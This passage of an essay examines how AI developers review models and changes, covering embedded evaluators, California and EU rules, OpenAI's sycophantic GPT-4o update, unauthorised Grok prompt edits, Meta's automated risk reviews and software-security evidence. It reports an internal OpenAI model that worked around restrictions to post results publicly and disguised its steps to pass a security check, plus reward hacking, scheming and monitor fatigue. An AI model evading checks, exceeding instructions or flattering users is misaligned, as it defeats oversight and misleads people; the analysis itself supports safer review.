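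Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

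These restrictions could affect what assessors find. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an assessor who could read staff messages or talk freely to engineers might have noticed that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the models' message board. An assessor who saw only alignment test results probably would not have noticed this.

| Review | What the reviewers can see | Control over publication |
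|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR on Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | No veto; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use, for four months | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can redact and request delays |
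| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment tests, for six weeks | Transluce publishes; OpenAI can redact and request delays |

Apollo may also explain publicly what conditions OpenAI placed on its work. Readers need this information to interpret a favourable report, because finding no sign of sabotage means much less if the team could not see the relevant logs.

### What California and the European Union require

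California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's internal governance, any use of outside evaluators, and how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. But the law does not require the company to hire outside evaluators, set up an internal audit function, or give a safety officer a veto. A company could comply even if its only reviewers were an advisory group that answers to the chief executive.

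SB 53 goes further in protecting individual employees. A large developer must give staff who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share these reports with its officers and directors at least every three months. This provides part of what Schuett wanted from internal audit, but it depends on an employee deciding to make a report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

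The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the three lines model. Companies choose whether to sign it, and many use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its eighth commitment, signatories assign separate responsibilities for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The board or an equivalent body must receive the results of the assurance work. Gomez and colleagues point out that each company can still decide who does this work and how. A signatory could therefore meet the commitment with a strong audit team or with a small one that sees little technical evidence.

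### Distance and knowledge

Reviewers who are more distant from a project can judge it more independently, but they have a harder time understanding it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use, and that a tester who sees only the model can't examine those procedures. Apollo works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident did happen before release.

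A reviewer reduces risk only by finding a flaw and then reporting it to somebody who will act. The number of flaws reported is therefore the number found multiplied by the share that the reviewer is willing and able to report. Suppose there are 100 serious flaws:

| Reviewer | Flaws found | Share reported | Flaws reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider who answers to the launch manager | 80 | 50% | 40 |
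| Outsider with little access | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| Insider who answers to the directors | 80 | 80% | 64 |
| Outsider with good access | 60 | 95% | 57 |

With these invented figures, the insider and the outsider start out about equally effective. Changing the insider's reporting line or improving the outsider's access helps far more than replacing one with the other. Using both reviewers helps further. If their misses are independent, the two reviewers in the bottom half of the table would together report about 85 of the 100 flaws.

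Good access could also make the outsider less candid, since people who share an office for months tend to become friends. In the example, the extra access would stop helping only if the share of findings that the outsider reports fell from 95 to about 63 per cent. Short assignments and cooling-off periods between jobs can limit the loss of candour, but a reviewer who leaves after six weeks has little time to learn where the problems are. A developer could instead keep its evaluators for longer and have a second organisation periodically re-examine a sample of their work.

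## Which changes and which findings come under review

Independent reviewers with good access can still miss a dangerous change because nobody submits it to them. They can also find a fault and have to let it through, because the company doesn't treat that kind of fault as a reason to stop. A company therefore has to settle which changes trigger a review and which findings can block a release. If either list is too short, even a strong board will stop few of the flaws that matter:

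share of serious flaws stopped = share that reach the board × share of those that the board finds × share of those findings that can block

Suppose 90 per cent of the retailer's serious flaws reach its board. The board finds 70 per cent of them, but it may stop a launch only for a breach of security or law. If half of the flaws it finds are such breaches, it stops about 32 per cent of all serious flaws. Reviewers who found every flaw that reached them would raise that share to 45 per cent. Letting the existing reviewers block a launch for any serious flaw would raise it to 63 per cent.

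### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

For each such update, staff often test many small changes to training separately, combine them in one model and evaluate the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a new reward signal, a score that steers the model during reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

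Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest reply 10 points and a flattering one 4. Two proposed signals each give the honest reply 5 points and the flattering one 9, and each would make up 35 per cent of the total score.

| Signals in use | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 10 | 4 | Honesty |
| Main signal and one new signal | 8.25 | 5.75 | Honesty |
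| Main signal and both new signals | 6.5 | 7.5 | Flattery |

A team that tested either new signal alone would see the honest reply's lead shrink from 6 points to 2.5. Training would still favour honesty, so the team might accept the change.

OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), but staff used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle. It reserves red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so it presumably did not red team this one.

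The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also talked to it. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were more concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between this unease and the favourable results, and it decided to launch the model.

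The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because success was measured partly by thumbs-up ratings. The update had also trained the model partly on these ratings, so a model that learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial. The designers' impressions came from a different source, so they deserved more weight than they would get if reviewers simply counted favourable results.

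Still, a company can't cancel every update that makes somebody uneasy. Suppose that 10 of 100 updates have a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 6 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90. Cancelling all 24 would hold back three sound updates for every flawed one. A short delay to write a test for whatever bothers the testers would be less disruptive. If that test caught 80 per cent of the flawed updates among those 24 and wrongly failed 5 per cent of the sound ones, the company would stop about five flawed updates and one sound one. OpenAI described its choice as launching or withholding, but it could also have asked the designers what felt off and used a test from its own researchers.

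### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its other tests and trials, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish known limitations even for small updates. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before launch.

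The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. The model's faults were deception and exceeding its instructions. In 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. The company has also widened its testing. *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published on 3 December 2026, describes fixed tests, simulated deployments, monitoring during training and internal use, and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour, and explains where each method falls short.

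Neither of these tests the hardest promise, which was to stop a launch because of testers' impressions even when the numbers look good. GPT-6.1 Astra had measurably worse results than its predecessor, so the numbers supported the researchers' concerns. If OpenAI has held back an update because it felt wrong to a few designers, outsiders would probably never have heard about it.

### Changes to a system prompt

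OpenAI's Sunday-night repair shows that staff can edit a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model, and that the edit can affect every conversation at once. If a company reviews new models but not new prompts, changes this broad can go out without review.

xAI did review prompts, at least on paper. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, blamed an unauthorised edit at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time to the prompt that Grok uses on the social network X. The edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, it violated company policy, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing code review for prompt changes.

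Three months earlier, in February, a similar change to Grok's prompt had instructed it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". X users found the instruction because they could read the prompt.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees editing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The second promise matters most. A review rule offers little protection if one person can bypass it, but software that blocks an edit until a second person approves it would prevent that.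 The developer would also need a way to make emergency repairs like OpenAI's and review them soon afterwards.

In July 2025 xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Users accused the company of tilting the chatbot to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). If this edit went through the new checks, xAI's reviewers considered it acceptable. Reviewing more edits ensures that somebody applies the company's standards to each one, but it doesn't improve the standards. Publishing the prompt at least lets outsiders object to the actual wording.

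### Meta's automated risk reviews

Reviewing every change takes a lot of people, so Meta turned to software. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of the company's risk assessments. Previously, human reviewers checked new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for dangers such as breaches of privacy and harm to children, and a feature could not reach billions of users without their approval.

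Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system. The decision lists risks and requirements, and the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements before launch. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or where the team wants advice, but the team decides whether to ask for this review.

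Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. It told reporters that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, and few people would call all of those decisions low-risk.

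Automation helps if it sorts projects correctly, because reviewers who see only a tenth of them have ten times as long for each. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that software could reduce duplicated effort, though people would have to check it. Human reviewers can also miss problems, as when Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff approved its rules on chatbots and children.

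The questionnaire is the weak point. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". The privacy campaign group EPIC argues that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people will use a product. That may be too strong as AI improves, but a better model would still rely on the product team's description, and even an honest description can leave out the danger, as with the retailer's rewritten average.

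Auditing a small random sample of the automated decisions would miss most of the risky changes. Suppose Meta makes 10,000 changes a year, software decides 9,000 of them, and 1 per cent of those 9,000 are seriously risky. An audit of a random 2 per cent of the software's decisions would probably include about two of the 90 risky changes. Meta would learn roughly how often the software was wrong, but the other 88 would remain in place. To stop them, Meta would need to check facts that the product team doesn't supply, such as which data the new code reads and whether children can use the feature.

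### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

Many review procedures focus on public release, but a model can do harm as soon as staff start using it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that developers should assess dangerous abilities earlier, because employees might misuse an unreleased model, the model might act against their wishes, or someone might steal its weights.

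OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers part of this period. Under the framework, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. The requirements for a High model used inside OpenAI depend on whether "deployment" includes use by staff.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access and monitored the model, which behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed.

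In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to an internal channel. The benchmark it was working on included instructions to publish them, so the model spent about an hour finding a way past its restrictions and published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. In another case, a security check blocked the model when it tried to obtain other systems' private answers. The model disguised what it was doing to get past the check, and openly told the user that it was doing so. The checks examined one step at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

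OpenAI suspended access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. Staff then reran a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

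This is good evidence that a finding from internal use can stop that use, which review only before a public launch could not have done. The retest was a weaker check because it used known failures that OpenAI had built its safeguards to catch, so a different failure might still get through. Withdrawal also couldn't undo everything. OpenAI quickly removed the public post, but other people had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries, which in this case led only to a series of better benchmark scores.

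The review also covered only part of what OpenAI's models were doing. Careful supervision of one group of users had not extended to OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, and on the day it published this account, the company linked the attack on Hugging Face to models in those tests. In August, OpenAI took a finer-grained approach, assessing individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

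### A board for internal deployment

More than a year before the withdrawal, the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed that each frontier developer create an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team. These bodies would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's rules through technical monitoring and human review.

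The rules would limit who may use a new model and for what. Before internal use, the developer would test for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, and document the results for selected staff and government agencies. Stix and colleagues worry most about a scheming model that helps with AI research, because it could gain resources and influence its successors before anyone noticed. They also expect companies to keep some of their best models in-house, so a review that waits for a public launch might never happen.

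A separate board would have a clear reason to meet before staff get access to a model, when a release board may have nothing on its agenda. But it would create another hand-off, and a release board that didn't know how the model had behaved when staff used it would lose some of the best available evidence. One board could avoid this by reviewing the model before first internal use and again before first public use, if its members had time for both. Stix and colleagues recommend their arrangement by analogy with other dangerous industries, such as those that handle toxins and new pesticides, and no developer has published a trial of it.

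Developers' requirements for internal use have varied. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asked companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One reported that all its outside tests of scheming, hacking and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) had come before deployment, while another completed its outside tests only afterwards. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally.

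### A minimum testing period

Developers can still rush a required assessment, so *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed waiting period. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies an exact set of weights. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults in more capable models take longer to appear.

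A version would have to wait if it were substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum level of ability would exempt harmless models, and a developer that wrongly classed a model as exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early for a specific incident, and a public body would confirm or revoke the decision. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, because a ban on training would give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

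On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, although he recommends 60 to 90 days, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported. The rule concerns AI research, so it is narrower than annawang's, which would cover nearly all internal work.

Fourteen days is short by the standards of outside testing. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most of the gravest risks. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release, apparently the longest documented period for a recent model at the time. A company's own staff can start sooner and may need less time to learn how the model works, so two weeks could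 still be useful.

The number and realism of the tests also matter. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If a fault appears once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is:

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

That is about 10 per cent for 1,000 runs and 95 per cent for 30,000. A developer with enough computing power could do 30,000 short runs in a few days. But if each task takes a week, a 14-day wait allows only two rounds, and staff would have little time to learn from the first before starting the second.

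Much of the debate about waiting periods is about how much they would slow AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures are broadly similar, but both estimates use the same forecasting model, so their agreement provides little extra evidence. Neither estimate covers how many faults the extra testing would catch, and catching them could make a short wait worthwhile even if it barely slowed research.

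Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor. Patel argues that a company that can't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it to build a more powerful one. Public users also try things that testers don't, and GPT-4o's users exposed its flattery within days. But a model that a determined stranger could trick into helping with a weapon may be much safer among vetted employees, and the developer can't undo harm done in those 90 days. Patel's proposal suits models whose main danger is subtle misbehaviour better than models whose main danger is misuse. *Beware delaying public deployment* shares part of Patel's concern and warns against holding back a public release while development and internal use continue.

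### More coverage or more careful reviewers

Each of these cases seems to call for more review, but reviewers have limited time and patience. Suppose a board that reviews only high-risk changes catches 42 per cent of all serious flaws. If it started reviewing every change, and had ten times as many to review with no more staff, it might not catch a larger share.

Nobody seems to have measured review fatigue at AI developers. Krieger's remark about box-checking is one former manager's judgement, and it concerns product teams assessing themselves rather than overworked reviewers. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models raises a more specific worry. When it detects possible misbehaviour, it can pause the work and alert the user. The user, who usually wants the task finished, may then continue if the alarm seems false.

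Suppose 10 of the model's 10,000 sessions involve serious misbehaviour. If the monitor catches 9 of those and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the rest, users will see about 100 false alarms and 9 real ones, and many will learn to click "continue". OpenAI says that its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. This could improve safety as well as convenience, because people are more likely to take real alarms seriously when there are fewer false ones. For the most serious alarms, someone other than the user should decide whether to continue.

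Review can therefore cover more changes without sending them all to the same board. Software can check every change without taking up much staff time, and it can block prompt edits that lack a second person's approval. The board can then focus on new models, new permissions and the first internal use of any substantially more capable system. Findings need a similar range of responses. A tester who feels that something is off could have the power to pause a launch for two or three days, after which the launch goes ahead unless a test or another reviewer supports the concern. Even that short a delay in April 2025 might have given OpenAI enough time to find out what was bothering its designers.

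## Earlier checks and the evidence from software security

Reviewers would have more time for each release if fewer flaws reached them, which is one attraction of early checks. The argument for them has four premises:

1. A flaw costs more to fix the later somebody finds it.
2. Early checks find the flaws that matter.
3. The benefit of finding them exceeds the cost of false alarms and lost time.
4. AI flaws resemble ordinary software flaws closely enough for the lesson to carry over.

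Researchers have tested parts of this argument on ordinary software for decades, and the results are more mixed than the advice to "shift left" suggests.

### Do late repairs cost more?

Many programmers learn that a mistake in a project's requirements can cost 100 times as much to fix late in the project as at the start. The figure comes from Barry Boehm, who described the effect in 1976 and presented it more fully in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). Boehm used data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs, the telephone company GTE and the defence contractor TRW. In the larger projects, the cost of a repair rose about a hundredfold before delivery. It rose less in small projects.

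The explanation is plausible, because one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, plus tests and manuals that somebody has to rewrite. But Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* that nearly every citation of the effect led back to Boehm. They identified only nine sources with evidence from real projects, and could rarely get the underlying data. For some of the original figures, it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sets of figures in support of the effect, but only Boehm's came from real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

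Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time and the stages at which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed, which let them compare a design mistake that a colleague caught in a design review with one that survived until system testing. Later repairs did not take consistently or substantially longer.

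Boehm's projects were large and dated from the era of punch cards, while the typical team in the newer data had six or seven people and tools that make code much easier to change. The newer data also stop at delivery, so they don't cover repairs to software that customers already use. Even so, Boehm's curve rose steeply before delivery, so a similar rise should have been visible in the newer data.

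A bigger difficulty is that all 171 teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own work against a list and colleagues then inspect it. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that promotes this method. They regard it mainly as a better way to record what a project does. But inspecting everything may also stop mistakes from spreading, and early checks would then partly explain why repair effort stayed flat.

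Neither set of data measures the harm a flaw causes. Restoring the missing check in the retailer's chatbot might take an engineer an hour whether it happens before or after launch, but after launch a stranger may already have copied the customer list. For security flaws, this harm usually matters far more than the engineer's time.

That weakens the case for checking early rather than later but still before launch. A test in the last week would prevent the leak just as well as a design review if it found the flaw and the company was willing to delay. Early checks are clearly better only if they find flaws that a late review would miss, or if a late repair is so disruptive that managers would rather accept the risk.

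### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) adds security work to every stage of a project. It grew out of the company's two-month halt to new development in 2002. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the stages.

| Stage | Security work |
|---|---|
| Requirements | An adviser from the central security team joins the planning |
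| Design | The team models threats and lists the parts that an attacker could reach |
| Coding | Developers follow coding rules, run scanners, review code and feed programs malformed inputs (fuzzing) |
| Verification | The team holds a "security push", a period of extra testing and review that includes old code |
| Release | The central team carries out a Final Security Review |
| After release | Staff investigate reported flaws and improve the tools that missed them |

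Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through most of this process. According to Microsoft, it had 63 per cent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000, which had not gone through the process. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reports 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003.

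The differences are large, but Lipner and Howard themselves called it premature to draw firm conclusions from such small samples. The figures count flaws found after release, so they depend on how hard people looked. The two systems also differed in other ways. Windows Server 2003 had safer default settings, partly because of its final review, and a flaw does less damage in a feature that is off by default.

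These results are also imperfect evidence for early checks, because Microsoft began the security push for Windows Server 2003 when the product had already reached the verification stage. Lipner and Howard explain that the push squeezed work that should have been spread across several stages into a short period. Microsoft also held pushes for SQL Server and Exchange Server before releasing service packs, which are collections of fixes for existing software. The best-known numbers in favour of the SDL are therefore mainly evidence that intensive security work helps, even when much of it comes late.

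Later evidence covers the process in the form Microsoft intended. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* cites fuzzing by Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher, which showed a significant fall in the vulnerabilities discovered. Fuzzing is a better measure than counting bulletins if the tester tests each version equally hard. The SDL still missed some serious flaws. Windows Vista went on sale with a vulnerability in its handling of animated cursors, and Stone (2007) recalls in *SDL Lessons learned from MS07-017* that people kept asking why the process had not caught it.

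### Thinking like an attacker

Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL. In threat modelling, a team lists what a system must protect, how somebody could reach it, and what would stop them. The retailer's designers might have asked what the chatbot could read and realised that it could read every customer's orders. They would then have had good reason to give it less access before anyone wrote the code with the missing check.

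The team's view was an opinion, and it is hard to test because nobody can count the flaws that a good threat model prevents. *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) describes a field study in which researchers taught threat modelling to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 were regularly using it in their work without further prompting. After 120 days, the defences they had designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts and dealt with three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers.

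The study is good evidence that ordinary security staff can learn threat modelling and get practical results from it. It had no comparison group, however, so some of the same defences might have been added anyway, and some of the blocked attempts might have failed without them. The participants were also protecting systems already in use, so the study can't show how much more threat modelling achieves at the design stage.

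### Designs that prevent flaws

A check is meant to catch mistakes after people make them, while a preventive design stops people from making certain mistakes. The retailer could ask a reviewer to confirm that every part of the chatbot checks who is logged in, or it could give the chatbot a database connection that returns only the logged-in customer's orders. With that connection, an engineer who forgot the check would not expose another customer's address.

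Google's work on Android is the best-measured example. Programs written in C and C++ can read or write outside the memory set aside for them, and attackers often exploit these errors to take control of a device. Languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin rule out most of them. Google chose to write new Android code in these languages and left most of the old code alone. It reasoned that old code becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws, so new code is the main source of flaws.

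Google (2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 per cent in six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

A falling share could also mean that other kinds of flaw had become more common. Suppose Android started with 100 vulnerabilities, 76 of them memory errors. If the other 24 stayed constant, memory errors would have to fall to about 8 to make up 24 per cent of the total. If the other kinds doubled to 48, memory errors would only have to fall to about 15. Google's earlier *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) shows that the number of memory errors did fall, at least in the first half of the period, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022.

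The new languages don't prevent every memory error. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its protections in sections marked "unsafe", and Google found a serious memory error in one such section of an image-reading program. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw never reached a public release and that another Android defence would have made it impossible to exploit. Google had kept its later safeguards even though Rust made them less necessary.

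Preventing a type of mistake also saves developers the work of investigating warnings about it. Vander Stoep reports that Google undoes changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as changes in C++, and that the Rust changes spend 25 per cent less time in code review. Developers may have chosen easier projects for Rust, but nothing here suggests that using the safer language slowed them down.

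However, designers can rule out only mistakes that they can define in advance. No programming language would have prevented the retailer's engineer from averaging the wrong set of orders.

### Warnings that developers ignore

Automatic scanners that look for suspicious patterns in code are among the cheapest early checks, but they raise false alarms. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* All 20 developers thought the tools were useful, but false alarms and badly presented warnings discouraged them from using them.

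The timing of a warning can matter as much as its accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes the introduction of a scanner called Infer. At first it ran overnight and gave developers a list of problems to fix. The team believed that fewer than 20 per cent of its warnings were false, yet developers fixed almost none of the problems. When the team instead showed developers the warnings while colleagues were reviewing the change that had caused them, the share fixed rose to more than 70 per cent, although the scanner was no more accurate.

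Because the scanner stayed the same, this is unusually clear evidence for checking early. A developer who is still working on a piece of code remembers what it does, whereas it may be hard to find someone willing to read a warning about code written last year. The comparison comes from one company, though, and measures how many warnings people acted on, not how much harm this prevented.

The value of a scan also depends on what a later review would have found. Suppose a scanner flags 50 places in the retailer's code, of which 5 are real flaws, and a developer takes half an hour to examine each place. Examining them all takes 25 hours. If the final review would catch 70 per cent of the real flaws anyway, the scan keeps 1.5 flaws, on average, from reaching customers. Leaving aside any savings on repairs, the scan is worthwhile if each of those flaws would do damage worth more than about 17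 hours of work.

Now suppose that developers are so used to false alarms that they dismiss four of the five real warnings. The scan still takes 25 hours but prevents only 0.3 flaws, so it is worthwhile only if each flaw would do at least about 83 hours' worth of damage. A leaking customer database would easily exceed that, but a misspelt button wouldn't justify the scan in either case.

### Which AI flaws can staff find early?

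Some AI flaws exist before training starts, and others appear only when there is a trained model to test.

| Flaw | Earliest useful check | What a later review still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data of unknown or suspicious origin | Before training | Look for effects of data that passed the check |
| Excessive access rights | During design | Confirm the settings of the live system |
| Vulnerable outside software or models | When choosing them, and at each update | Check for newly discovered flaws |
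| Test environment open to the internet | Before each test | Watch for routes that nobody knew about |
| Dangerous capability | On intermediate versions during training | Test the final version |
| Deceptive or flattering behaviour | On intermediate versions during training | Test the final version with its prompt and tools |

The upper four rows describe problems that software engineers would recognise. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adapts the agency's general advice on secure software to the development of AI models. It recommends that developers analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it, and record where the data came from when they know. It does not cover deploying or operating AI systems. It can help a company decide what to check, but it does not measure results, so a company cannot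 use it to estimate how much risk the checks would remove.

Early checks on data may be more valuable in AI than in ordinary software. An engineer can delete a poisoned file in seconds before training, but afterwards its influence is spread across the model's weights, and the surest way to remove it may be to retrain the model. If pre-training takes months, repair costs could rise as steeply with delay as they do on Boehm's curve. This is an inference from how training works. Nobody seems to have measured repair costs at AI developers as Menzies and colleagues did for ordinary software.

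Test environments are another good candidate for earlier checks. A quick attempt to reach a website would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but probably not the unknown flaws in OpenAI's shared service. Fuzzing or threat modelling the service would have been more likely to find those.

Capabilities are different because nobody writes them into a design. OpenAI's staff could not have found Astra's ability to break into browsers by reading the code that trained it. But they could test intermediate versions of a model, as K2-Horizon's developers did throughout their work. Such a test can give a company time to strengthen its security before the model becomes more capable.

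A reassuring test result on an intermediate version is weak evidence that the final version is safe, because the model may gain an ability late in training and post-training may change how it behaves. Changes that look harmless separately can also cause problems when combined, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4o. A dangerous result is more likely to hold for the final version. If a model can find serious flaws in a browser halfway through training, the developer should assume that the finished version can too, until tests show otherwise.

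Staff can sometimes check for the causes of bad behaviour before it appears. Anthropic suspects that faulty training tasks, which rewarded models for cheating, contributed to its hacking incidents. It had flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks as faulty, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. Early checks on AI training can therefore fail in the same way as code scanners.

### Rehearsing a release

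OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer way to test a model's behaviour before release. Staff take recent conversations between users and an older model and remove identifying information. They delete the older model's last reply and have the new model write its own. Another model then labels any misbehaviour. Staff use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can then check the forecast against real conversations.

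OpenAI tried this on four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, it forecast the frequency of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tool use. Across the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

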